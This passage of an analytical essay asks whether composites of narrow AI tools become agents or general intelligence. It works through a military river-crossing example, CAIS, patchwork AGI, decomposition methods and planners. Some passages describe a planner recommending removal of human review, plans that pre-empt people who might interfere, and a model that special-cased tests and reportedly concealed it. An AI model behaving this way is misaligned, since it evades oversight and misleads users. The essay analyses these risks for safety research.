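Both of those arguments concern how people build and use a system. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, looks at the plans a tool would produce. In *Tools want to become agents*, he supposes that a tool has to find the best way to reach some goal using its controller's resources, such as money, energy and social power. The tool is itself one of those resources, and may be the most effective. For almost any goal, he argues, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could involve people consulting the tool often and always following its advice.

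A fairly ordinary planning program could produce such a recommendation. Suppose it estimates that the crossing will take 60 hours, including six reviews of 2 hours each, and one of its possible measures is to let software redirect convoys without approval. That measure would remove the reviews and cut the crossing to 48 hours, so the program would rank the plan that includes it first, even though the program has no ambitions of its own.

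Without that entry or that option, the result disappears. The targeting tool can only rank targets, so it can't recommend its own promotion. Commenters on Armstrong's post objected that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop would not create an agent that kept going. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan can still be to build an agent. Armstrong called his argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about other AI designs. He accepted in the discussion that it's easy to construct a toy case and much harder to know how far it generalises.

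He also writes that the tool would be motivated to bring about the change, but this doesn't follow from the ranking. A planner built like Drexler's adviser, which scores plans by their value if followed, would display the 48-hour plan, and the commander could refuse it. The danger is greater when the change is buried in a long plan that nobody reads closely.

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky concerns this step, in which a person reads and understands the plan. Yudkowsky identifies four components of Karnofsky's tool-AGI that nobody knew how to build: one that understands the user's wishes, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without checking every possibility, and one that explains the result. An agent would need most of the same machinery, so he expects the two systems to look much more alike inside than outside.

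The explaining component causes the most trouble. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't check that the protein will fold as predicted. A program required to produce plans that the user can understand has to choose its explanations by predicting their effects on the user's beliefs. It may choose a grim forecast that comes true because the user gives up if it scores the accuracy of those beliefs, or a useful falsehood if it scores the final outcome. Drexler's adviser avoids the second problem but still has to explain plans that people can't verify.

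In the reply, Yudkowsky allows that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, and argues mainly that building one safely would take the same expertise as building a safe agent. Later debates produced a stronger argument, that the danger lies in the search for powerful plans and not in whoever decides or acts. On this view, plans that reliably achieve something difficult tend to deal with obstacles in advance, including people who might interfere. A person who carries out such a plan without seeing this takes the actions that the tool could not take itself.

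Whether this applies to composed narrow tools depends on what they search. A chess engine can beat any grandmaster, but it searches only legal moves, so its search can't produce a plan to bribe its opponent. A fixed program that combines 20 targets, 15 routes and 10 timetables has 3,000 possible plans, and the staff could have all of them checked. A planner that writes 10-step plans using 50 kinds of step has 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, possible plans. Nobody can check that many, and requiring each step to be harmless won't exclude plans whose steps are harmful in combination.

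Joining tools can push a system towards the second case. The targeting tool has no record of the commander, but a shared picture that lists every cause of delay will include the commander's review. A planner that uses this picture can treat the review as one more delay to remove.

### Can long-term planning be divided?

Ngo is broadly sympathetic to part of CAIS. He thinks AI services could well replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs significantly before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he argues that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure its safety, and that weaker services are harder to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

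Ngo gives his own writing as an example of work that doesn't divide easily. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold the impression while another wrote the essay. A trained system may well develop modules, but Ngo doubts that modules whose roles and connections people can specify, or even understand, will compete with ones that training produces freely.

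His most important point about composites concerns the overseer, the service that combines all the others. He accepts that developers can train many services to be bounded and short-sighted. But an overseer that allocates other services on a large scale seems different to him, because it would need broad knowledge of the world and probably arbitrarily long episodes (the periods over which training adds up a system's rewards). If the overseer had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them.

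The bridge example shows why episode length matters. With *w* at 1, an overseer that chooses on Tuesday with one-day episodes doesn't count the convoys' 6-hour detour, which falls on Thursday. It compares 10 hours of delay from destroying the bridge with 7 from cratering the road, and destroys the bridge. With four-day episodes it subtracts the detour, which leaves 4 hours for the bridge, so it craters the road.

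The logistics tool could also produce the right answer by attaching a penalty of 6 hours to losing the bridge before Thursday. An overseer with one-day episodes would then compare 10 − 6 with 7 and choose the road, without considering anything after Tuesday night. So bounded services can make good long-term choices if something else supplies the right penalties. The right penalty is easy to set when the bridge is needed for a convoy already in the timetable. It's far harder to set for an opportunity that nobody has foreseen, and whatever sets it has to do the long-term thinking that the overseer doesn't do.

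Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself from bounded services, and says that the real disagreement would then be about how well such a division competes. That is an empirical question, and a later piece, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, gives some reason for caution about the answer. It starts from the observation that AI systems have solved several grand challenges, including chess, with much less generality than people had expected. Long-term planning might be another such case, though a staff's problems, unlike chess, have no fixed rules.

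### A thin agent on a large predictor

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online supplement, focuses less on what a tool would recommend and more on how developers train modern models. Developers grow these systems instead of designing them in detail, so they can't just decide that a model will be a docile tool. Training models to be effective on harder and longer tasks tends to make them more driven. Companies also want agents because their customers and investors want them.

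One of its examples is Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked to write code that passed a set of tests, it sometimes returned the expected test values without solving the general problem. Some users said it also hid this from them. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but its training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed. The example shows that a model can learn to aim at something other than the user's request. It doesn't show a goal that outlasts the task, and it concerns one general model, not a set of narrow tools. It is relevant to a composite system if such a model orchestrates the tools, but hardly relevant if a fixed program integrates them.

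The book divides intelligence into prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains that developers can score predictions by the logarithm of the probability a system assigned to the truth. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that including steering in the definition of intelligence makes every intelligent system an agent from the start. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and steering requires prediction plus feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals.

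That criticism of the definition is fair, but it offers little reassurance about composites, because joining the tools supplies nearly everything on Reason's list. An automated staff would get feedback from its analysis tool, memory from its shared picture, actuators from the units that follow its orders, and a persistent goal from the standing order to be across by Friday.

Another reply is that people will build agents, but the intelligence those agents use can come from a model without goals. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues this in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and the machine together. The vast majority of the computation used to train GPT models goes into learning to continue a text, and Barak regards the result as a general problem-solver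 without goals, which any agent can use. He estimates that in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computation, and a light layer of further training and instructions would account for the rest.

An essay published by the AI company Conjecture similarly distinguishes a predictor from the characters it can simulate. Just as the laws of physics govern rocks and agents with different values without sharing any agent's goals, one model can produce the behaviour of many different agents. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a response to the book, praises its distinction between prediction and steering and says there is plenty of room to improve prediction.

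In the discussion under his post, Barak says he isn't disputing that agents are useful or claiming that humans must always stay in the loop. He tells Gwern that a developer can't take trillions of training steps if the model must act and wait for a reward after each one, so most of the learning has to come from prediction on fixed data. He expects many agents with competing aims to draw on the same predictors, which would make a single dominant AI less likely but wouldn't necessarily make the world safer. A commenter replies that such a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, citing AutoGPT, a 2023 program that called a language model in a loop. The commenter adds that competition pushes developers to do this.

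Barak's reply weakens Gwern's claim that the most intelligent systems will be agents all the way through. But the layer that turns predictions into actions can control a system while using little of its computation, because it selects which questions to ask, which proposed plans to carry out and when to stop. Barak says his picture doesn't solve the safety problem. The 99.9% figure was also an estimate for 2023 models. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the layer probably accounts for a larger share now.

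The forklift is also a general model, so he is describing a general system that isn't an agent but becomes one when a small layer is added. A thin layer over strictly narrow tools would have to do more. For the clash over the bridge, it could be just a stored value of *w* and a rule that compares two numbers. But if the brigade's orders changed to something that none of the four tools was built for, the layer would have to work out what inputs to give them, and it is unclear how thin it could remain.

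## The case that a network of specialists becomes general intelligence

Even if four tools and a thin layer above them cannot handle an unfamiliar order, a larger network might. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a version of this argument, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in December 2025. They think general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents that pass work to one another, even though no single agent is general. They call the members sub-AGI agents and expect them to differ in their skills and in their affordances, meaning the tools, data and permissions they can use. The hypothesis does not address whether the group would have goals of its own.

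Part of the reasoning is economic. One general model may be cheaper to build than thousands of specialists, but running the largest model costs more than most tasks are worth, so firms often choose smaller models that are good enough. The researchers therefore expect a market of cheap, specialised agents to develop, along with systems that send each task to a suitable agent.

### Four agents and a financial report

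In their hypothetical example, agent A, the orchestrator, receives a request for a financial analysis of a company. It asks agent B, which can search the web, for market news and the company's filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report.

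B can find a filing but can't extract its figures. C can extract them, but only once B has supplied the filing. D needs those figures for its calculations, and A needs the others' work to write the report. The group can therefore produce a report that no member could produce alone.

A has the hardest job. Suppose the news gives the company's revenue as $410 million and the filing gives it as $380 million. A has to notice the difference and work out the reason, which might be that the higher figure includes a business the company has since sold. Otherwise D will calculate the wrong trend, even if it makes no error itself. To do this, A needs some understanding of company accounts and of the three other agents' work.

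### What the network needs

The specialists in the network need complementary skills and a common way to communicate. If 50 agents used different formats, connecting every pair would take 1,225 adaptors, whereas with a shared protocol each agent would need only one. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI systems to data sources.

Delegation also has to save more than it costs. Suppose A's own mistakes in reading a filing cost $5 on average, while C's cost $1 and C charges $1. Using C saves $3, but if finding C, explaining the job and checking the result costs $4, A will do the work itself. The DeepMind researchers expect the network to stay sparse if these costs are high and to grow quickly if they are very low.

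The last condition is a capable orchestrator, and improving it could make the transition sudden. If a job takes five delegations and the orchestrator gets each one right with an independent probability of 0.6, it will complete 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of its jobs. At 0.95, it will complete about 77%, even if the other agents do not improve.

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, also argues that AI mainly lacks coordination. He proposes a layer that selects relevant patterns from language models, checks the reasoning, remembers earlier commitments and decides when to answer or refuse. In one of his tests, two examples in which a minus sign meant "add" changed every tested model's answer to 8 − 3 from 5 to 11. This shows that a small change in instructions can abruptly change what one model does, but it's only weak evidence that a network would abruptly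 become general. Chang's argument also gives little support to the case for narrow tools, because he says the layer needs a rich store of patterns to draw on.

The DeepMind researchers think the transition might also happen without a central orchestrator. D might receive the request, find that it has no figures and hire C. C would then hire B to find the filings. Each agent would only need to identify what it lacked and where to buy it.

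### When a network would count as general

The researchers would recognise a patchwork AGI by what it can do. The group would have to routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, and do so across enough domains to count as general. The financial team meets the first condition, but in only one domain. A directory of a thousand unconnected tools might cover many domains and still fail the first condition, because a single tool could do each task alone. How many domains are enough is a matter of judgement.

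People might not notice when a network first met both conditions. The agents could belong to different companies, each of which saw only its own part of the work, and a group might exist for only one job. Fifty agents can form more than two million different groups of five, so nobody could test them all beforehand. The decisive change might be a routine update to an orchestrator. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi warns that benchmarks for individual agents could miss intelligence that comes from their interactions. The DeepMind researchers therefore want monitors to look for sudden jumps in what a whole network can do, as one of several safeguards.

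They also describe a weaker case, in which an AI system sets the objectives and people do narrow jobs for it. A clerk might photograph a paper record for the financial report without learning what it was for. This reverses the arrangement at the river, where people choose the objective and software does the bounded tasks. The weaker case could also arrive earlier, because people can supply skills that the software lacks. But the clerk is still a general intelligence, and can notice that the record is forged or refuse to hand it over, so some of the network's generality would come from people.

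### Groups of agents that are already general

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to agents that each match a median person on most cognitive tasks, and ask whether many of them could together form an artificial superintelligence (ASI). They would count a system as an ASI only if it reliably outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology.

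The agents might form a fully automated corporation, or trade in an economy where prices and auctions coordinate their work. Central control might also work better for them than it does for people. A large company needs layers of managers because its chief executive can't talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive more or less could.

In this version every member is already general, so the network only has to increase that generality. Specialisation may have little to do with the increase. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because the members are one general model with different prompts, or general agents that have divided up the work. The gains often come from working in parallel. Five copies of a model can read 500 filings in a fifth of the time, but they can't read anything that one copy couldn't. Genewein and colleagues leave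 open whether deeper specialisation will matter more in future.

### Sub-AGI agents and narrow tools

The same doubt applies to the financial example. If B, C and D are copies of one language model with different permissions, A may lack only access. With a search tool and a code interpreter, it could perhaps write the whole report alone. The group would still have a capability that no member had, but only because of how somebody divided the permissions.

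The term "sub-AGI" hides this, because an agent can fall short of general intelligence by a little or by a lot. A language-model agent might read almost any document, follow instructions in plain English and write code, yet lose track of projects that last longer than a day. That agent would be sub-AGI but would have very little in common with a route planner.

A team of truly narrow tools would look different. B could be a keyword search, C a program that reads tables in standard filings, and D a program that fits trend lines. A could be a fixed script that runs them in order and pastes the results into a template. This would probably work for companies that file standard forms, and no component could do it alone, so the claim that a group can do what its members can't holds for narrow tools too. But the script would become unreliable when the news and the filing gave different revenues,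 unless a programmer had foreseen the problem. This example gives no reason to think that adding more tools would make the team general.

Gharbawi's hypothesis concerns agents "each specialised in narrow tasks", which is closer to this second team. His examples include AI systems that manage logistics networks and traffic signals, where many parts coordinate on one kind of task. He also cites DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached expert level at the game StarCraft II. Its developers trained many agents against one another, but a single agent played each game. Gharbawi concedes that his examples lack the agency and intentionality that he thinks general intelligence needs. Their lack of breadth seems more important, since a general system need not be an agent.

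Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more precise case for specialists in *Position*. They assume that there are *K* types of task, and that inputs for any one type vary in at most *d* dimensions, while the data as a whole varies in a much larger number, *D*. A single model trained on *N* examples has an error of roughly *N*^(−1/*D*). Specialists with a perfect router, a program that sends each input to the right specialist, have a total error of roughly *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*).

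With *K* = 10, *d* = 4 and *D* = 20, and ignoring constants, the two errors are equal at 100,000 examples. At 100 million, the single model's error is about 0.40 and the specialists' is 0.10. The comparison is biased towards the specialists because it assumes that they work within the simple structure of their own tasks while the single model never discovers any structure, although large models do discover some.

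Real routers make mistakes, and they make more as *K* grows. Liao and colleagues conclude that overall error falls and then rises as *K* increases, so an intermediate number of specialists is best. In their formula, however, the specialists' own error also rises with *K*, so overall error falls at first only if finer division makes each task simpler and lowers *d*.

The greater difficulty for narrow tools is that *K* is fixed. The router must choose one of *K* specialists, so it would send a new type of task to one trained for something else. Liao and colleagues quote the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. A fixed set of specialists acquires no new skills after training.

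### Tasks that no tool covers

Perhaps that standard is too strict, since human experts also struggle outside their specialities. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) uses this point to argue that an "archipelago" of millions of truly narrow modules could be a general intelligence. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who contrast "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" with intelligence, which they hold means solving many problems with a few ideas. Physicists do this when they use the inverse-square law for both gravity and electric charge.

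Kilov answers that people rarely meet that standard. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. In one experiment, people read about a general who divided his army and attacked a fortress from several directions at once. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it.

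But in another experiment in the same series, everyone solved the problem after the researchers told them to use the story. The accountants could also study the new law, which a module built for the old one cannot do. Kilov's evidence shows that people have less ready-made generality than they seem to, but they can learn new skills when they find a gap. His modules are isolated and share no representations, so the archipelago he describes has no way to add a new module.

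Suppose the brigade has crossed the river and then gets a new order to supply water to 3,000 displaced people and find out whether the town's wells are safe. The staff could plan the deliveries with the logistics tool by entering litres of water in place of litres of fuel. But none of the four tools can test a well, so the staff would need another tool for that.

Engineers can build the logic of any digital computer from copies of a single part, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. So using narrow parts doesn't by itself limit what an assembly of them can calculate. But someone has to work out how to arrange the parts for each new task, and the gates can't do that. An orchestrator that could do it for any task would itself be general, even if all its tools were narrow. It would still be limited by the tools it had, and couldn't, for example, test a well without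 a sensor.

### Services that build services

Drexler's fallback services are meant to fill such gaps. In a talk (EA Global, 2018), he said that comprehensive AI services crucially include "the service of developing new services". His full report (Future of Humanity Institute, 2019) adds that a new capability doesn't require a system to modify itself. A separate service could build the well tester and connect it to the rest.

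That service would first have to detect that no existing tool fits. It would then have to determine what the new tool should measure and report, collect samples from wells in known condition, train a model on the results and test it. Narrow programs can do some of this. A similarity search can show that even the nearest tool is a poor match. Genewein and colleagues list automated searches for better network designs and training settings among the ways software already helps improve AI.

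But these searches start with a dataset and a measure of success. For the wells, someone must first decide which contaminants to look for and whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. That takes knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the brigade's situation. In Drexler's talk, human developers build each advance in AI into a wider range of services, so people would still be supplying much of this knowledge. The work also takes time, which matters if the 3,000 people need drinking water on Monday.

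If a single system could collect the samples, train a model and test it for any new task, that system would already be generally intelligent by Drexler's own definition, and the network would no longer consist only of members that lack generality. Alternatively, several narrow services could each handle one of these steps. The hypothesis could then hold for truly narrow tools, provided that an equally narrow service could coordinate them on a job that nobody had planned.

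## When simple rules can coordinate specialised tools

How much intelligence the integrating part needs depends mainly on how strongly the tasks are coupled. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic explanation. A thief opening a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, must try about half of the 100¹⁰ combinations on average, or 50 billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time in about 500 tries, because each click confirms one dial's setting regardless of the others.

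Each of the staff's four tools has a measure of success that shows when its setting is right. In the bridge example, the best setting for targeting depended on the setting for logistics, so the two tools produced a bad plan even though each was right by its own measure.

Most real systems fall between the faulty safe and the sound one. Simon pictures a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be almost equally warm, but the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building will be at one temperature. Simon calls a system like this nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only through some aggregate in the long run,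 so one thermometer per room can replace a thermometer in every cubicle.

Nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all imaginable systems, but Simon found them common in nature and society. The price of a commodity, for example, depends mostly on a few other commodities and on overall measures such as the average price level. Departments in an organisation are another example, because most people deal with only a few others. He noted that household consumption is an exception, because it has strong links to most other parts of the economy. We should therefore check in each case whether a staff's work divides along the same lines as its tools.

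### Sharing six trucks

When the parts interact only through a shared resource, a very simple program can coordinate them exactly. The staff at the river has 6 trucks that can carry either rockets for the strikes or fuel for the convoys. The targeting tool scores *x* trucks at 12*x* − *x*², and the logistics tool scores *y* trucks at 8*y* − *y*². Both scores are in hours of friendly delay, the same unit used with *w* to value delaying the enemy.

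A coordinating program announces a price per truck, and each tool requests the number that maximises its score minus the cost. An extra truck is worth about 12 − 2*x* to targeting, which therefore requests trucks until that figure falls to the price *p*. This gives *x* = 6 − *p*/2, and the same reasoning gives *y* = 4 − *p*/2 for logistics. The program adds up the two requests and raises the price by 1 if they exceed 6:

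| Price | Targeting requests | Logistics requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

(Half a truck means a truck for half the day.) At a price of 4, the requests fit and the program stops. The allocation is worth 32 + 12 = 44 hours, the highest possible total. Moving one truck in either direction would reduce it to 42.

The coordinating program has no access to the two formulas and no information about rockets, fuel or the river. It would work equally well for hospital beds. It is not a general intelligence, and it is not an agent, because it applies the same rule regardless of the effects. If a fault made requests rise with the price, the program would keep raising the price indefinitely.

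Mathematicians call this method dual decomposition or Lagrangian decomposition. *Decomposition Methods*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd, gives the general version. The program raises the price of each over-requested resource and lowers the price of each under-requested one, though never below zero. Each change is the excess demand multiplied by a step length that somebody has to choose. In the truck case, a step length of 1 moves the price from 2 to 4 in one step, while a step length of 2 makes it swing between 2 and 6 indefinitely.

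Until the price settles, the tools' plans may together require more trucks than exist. Boyd also describes primal decomposition, which avoids this. The program divides the trucks itself and has each tool calculate what one more would be worth. With 3 trucks each, one more is worth 6 hours to targeting and 2 to logistics, so the program shifts trucks towards targeting until one more is worth 4 hours to both. If the orders had to go out early, the staff could use any of the divisions reached along the way.

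### What the truck case assumes

The example depends on smooth, diminishing returns. If the rockets belong to a battery that needs all 6 trucks to move, they might be worth 30 hours with 6 trucks and nothing with 5. Targeting would then request 6 trucks at any price below 5 and none at any price above 5. Logistics requests 1.5 trucks at that price, so total demand drops from 7.5 to 1.5 and no price brings it to the 6 available. A direct comparison shows that targeting should get all the trucks, since that is worth 30 hours and logistics could never get more than 16 from them. But someone would have to notice that the price rule had failed and make that comparison. Boyd's guarantees assume convex problems, so they don't cover all-or-nothing choices like this one.

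Simple tools are also easier to coordinate in this case because they take the price as given. A targeting program that predicted how its own requests moved the price could ask for fewer trucks to keep the price low. With the formulas above, it would do best by taking about 2.7 trucks at a price of 1.3. Its score after paying for them would rise from 16 to 21.3 hours, but the total for the staff would fall from 44 to 40.4. Such a program would be an agent, because it would be choosing its requests for their effects.

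The trucks also have to be the only coupling. Suppose both kinds of truck use one narrow road, and each pairing of a rocket truck with a fuel truck causes *c* hours of congestion, or *cxy* in total. Neither tool's score includes this cost, so the price rule still gives 4 trucks to targeting and 2 to logistics:

| Congestion per pair | Total under the price rule | Best possible total | Best division |
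|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 44 | 4 and 2 |
| 0.2 | 42.4 | 42.42 | 4.1 and 1.9 |
| 1 | 36 | 37 | 5 and 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 36 | 6 and 0 |

Ignoring a weak coupling causes almost no loss, which is why near-decomposability is useful. As the coupling gets stronger, the loss grows faster than the coupling does.

The truck price doesn't reflect the clash over the bridge, which is a strong coupling. The program could settle at 4 while the targeting tool's plan destroyed the bridge that the 2 fuel trucks had to cross. One remedy is to price the bridge as well. Boyd observes that one can write any coupling between parts as a requirement that their separate copies of a shared variable agree. Here the variable would be whether the bridge is standing on Thursday. Destroying the bridge instead of cratering the road gains targeting 3*w* hours and loses logistics 6. If *w* is 1, any price between 3 and 6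 hours leads both tools to leave the bridge alone. If *w* is 3, a price between 6 and 9 leads targeting to choose the strike and logistics to accept the detour.

So a simple rule can resolve even this clash once somebody has put the bridge on the list of things with prices. Making that list is harder, because two tools might also depend on the same radio frequency, spell of good weather or team of engineers, and a coordinator that only adjusts prices can't detect an item that nobody listed.

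Somebody also supplied the common scale by choosing *w*, the weight that makes the targeting tool's measure of enemy delay comparable with the logistics tool's score. If the targeting tool estimates that *x* trucks would produce 6*x* − *x*²/2 hours of enemy delay, the formula above is that estimate with *w* set at 2. With *w* at 1, the same rule would give targeting about 3.3 trucks and logistics 2.7, and with *w* at 4, about 4.7 and 1.3. The price settles just as smoothly each time, and nothing in the process indicates which allocation serves the operation. The coordinator can be simple partly because a person has already made the hardest judgement, which was how to express the staff's goal in *w*.

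### Planners that search a written model

Some programs can find conflicts that nobody explicitly listed. A domain-independent planner, for example, takes a description of a domain, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. Programmers have used the same kind of planner for parcel delivery and for Mars rovers, with a different description each time.

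STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, shows what the description contains. Its author lists the facts that can be true or false. For each action, the author then states which facts must hold beforehand, which become true afterwards and which stop being true. For the river, two actions would be enough to expose the clash:

| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
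| Convoy crosses | Convoy on near bank; bridge standing | Convoy on far bank | Convoy on near bank |
| Aircraft strike bridge | Aircraft ready; bridge standing | Enemy reserves delayed | Bridge standing |

If the goal is "convoy on far bank and enemy reserves delayed", a planner that tries the strike first fails because the convoy can no longer cross. It then tries sending the convoy across before the aircraft strike, which works. Neither of the original tools could propose this compromise. Nobody had to write a rule about bridges that convoys need, because the conflict follows from two accurate descriptions that different people could have written separately.

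The quality of the plan depends on those descriptions. If the convoy entry didn't require a standing bridge, the planner would put the strike first. Basic STRIPS also doesn't model dates or durations, so it can't represent a counterattack expected before Thursday, and it assumes that every action works. When a strike misses, the staff can correct the starting situation and run the search again. This works for any surprise they can describe using the existing facts. The planner couldn't handle an order to test a town's wells, because the model contains no wells. "Domain-independent" therefore describes the search, which falls well short of general intelligence because a person has to supply each new domain.

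Searching can also take too long. *From One to Many*, a 2008 planning workshop paper by Brafman and Domshlak, works out how search time depends on the coupling between agents that act together. An agent here is anything with its own set of actions, such as a truck. The method separates each agent's internal actions, which affect no other agent, from its public ones. A truck's moves between depots are internal, but loading a parcel that another truck could also collect is public. The planner first tentatively picks which public actions each agent will take and when, then checks that no agent destroys a condition another needs. Each agent fills in its own internal actions between the public ones.

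Brafman and Domshlak proved that the extra computation needed to plan for the group grows exponentially with only two quantities: the largest number of public actions any single agent needs, and how densely the agents depend on one another, which is roughly how many others each must coordinate with. If both stay fixed, the extra computation grows polynomially, which is comparatively slow, with the number of agents and the length of their plans.

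Suppose 4 agents each have 10 possible public actions and can each use 2 of them. The method then has 8 time slots, and each agent has about (10 × 8)² = 6,400 candidate schedules. With 40 agents, it has 80 slots and about 640,000 candidates per agent, which a computer can still handle. But if the original 4 agents need 5 public actions each, there are 20 slots, and each agent has about (10 × 20)⁵, or 320 billion, candidates. A few tightly coupled tools can therefore be much harder to plan for than many loosely coupled ones.

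The result makes Simon's point precise for planning, but only for cooperative agents that have complete information and whose actions always succeed. A staff facing an enemy has neither complete information nor certainty that its actions will succeed. The result is also a worst-case bound, so a planner may do much better on a particular problem.

### A language model that suggests plans

Writing the descriptions is slow, and much of what goes into them is ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that a truck can't cross a missing bridge. Language models contain a lot of this knowledge, but it is unreliable. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a language model to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

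In this design, a user first works with the language model to fill the gaps in a request, and the model then proposes a complete plan. Converters translate the plan into the format that each checking program, or critic, requires. Hard critics test whether the steps can happen in the proposed order, whether the timing works and whether there are enough resources. One might be VAL, which tests plans against a written domain model. Soft critics assess style and preferences, and may be language models. A controller collects the objections and sends them back to the language model as a new prompt. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts a plan.

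For the crossing, the language model might propose a strike on Wednesday and a convoy on Thursday. A critic for routes would flag that the convoy has no bridge. The next proposal might move the strike to Thursday night, and the critics for fuel, timing and aircraft would test it in turn. The existing tools could do some of this checking, since a logistics program that finds routes can also report that a proposed route doesn't exist.

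Kambhampati and colleagues say critics are easier to combine than planners. Two planners can each return a good plan that rules out the other's, whereas two critics examine the same plan and both have to accept it. They compare combining critics to mission planning at NASA, where people and programs each certify that they have no objection from their own point of view.

Any plan that passes is correct according to the hard critics' models. If no critic checks whether the bridge can bear a loaded fuel truck, a plan can pass and the bridge can still collapse. Passing also doesn't show which plan is better. Cratering the road and destroying the bridge after the convoy has crossed might both pass, and choosing between them would again require a value for *w*.

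People are involved at two points. Experts help write and approve the models behind the critics once for each domain, and users clarify what they want once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop itself, partly because checking plan after plan would take too much of their time, and partly because a person who keeps correcting a language model may end up doing the planning without realising it.

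In this design, a general language model, a fairly simple controller and people provide the integration. If a narrow program that generated random plans replaced the language model, the critics would still guarantee correctness, but the loop would almost never finish. The earlier example has about 10¹⁷ possible ten-step plans, so something has to propose plausible ones. A narrow search program can do this where a formal model exists, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that it may then use orders of magnitude less computation. The language model is more useful where the request is too loose or too unfamiliar for a formal planner.

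Their title claim, that language models can't plan, rests on tests of models from 2023 and 2024 and is a poor guide to later ones. Their explanation of the failures is more durable. They argue that a model can recall what usually goes into a plan without working out how the steps interfere. They report that language models did better when interactions between actions were removed, so the difficulty again came from how the steps interact. External checks are also useful for a much stronger planner, as long as it sometimes makes mistakes that a program can detect.

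### What a broadly capable composite must contain

All these methods build in knowledge about the world, whether in the tools' value formulas, a planner's list of actions or a bank of critics. A mathematical result suggests that even a cleverer arrangement would need such knowledge. The result concerns world models, which are internal representations that predict what follows from actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires only that a world model capture the properties that matter for its purpose, so it can leave out a great deal.

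*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which state the environment is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions available, and faces probabilities that don't change over time. Somebody else gives the agent its goals, each of which is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance.

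Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can observe which actions the agent would choose for different goals can then calculate an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.075 for 101 steps and 0.024 for 1,001 steps. An agent that can handle longer sequences must therefore contain a more accurate model. For rare events, the bound is large relative to their probability, so an imperfect agent may have learned very little about them.

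In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a truck gets through a muddy road with probability 0.7, and the agent will send it ten times. The observer tells the agent to pick one of two goals with its first action: at most 6 successful trips, or more than 6. The second has a probability of about 0.65, so a good agent picks it. If the observer changes the dividing line to 7, the first goal becomes the more likely one, at about 0.62, and the agent switches. From the switch, the observer can infer that the truck's chance is near 0.7, even if the agent has no number labelled "chance of getting through".

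The requirement doesn't apply to agents that only need to achieve an immediate result. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy from which nothing about the probabilities can be inferred. To get a truck through on the next trip, the agent only has to pick the better road, not estimate how good it is. Many narrow tools have similarly short tasks, so the theorem gives no reason to expect every one of them to have a world model.

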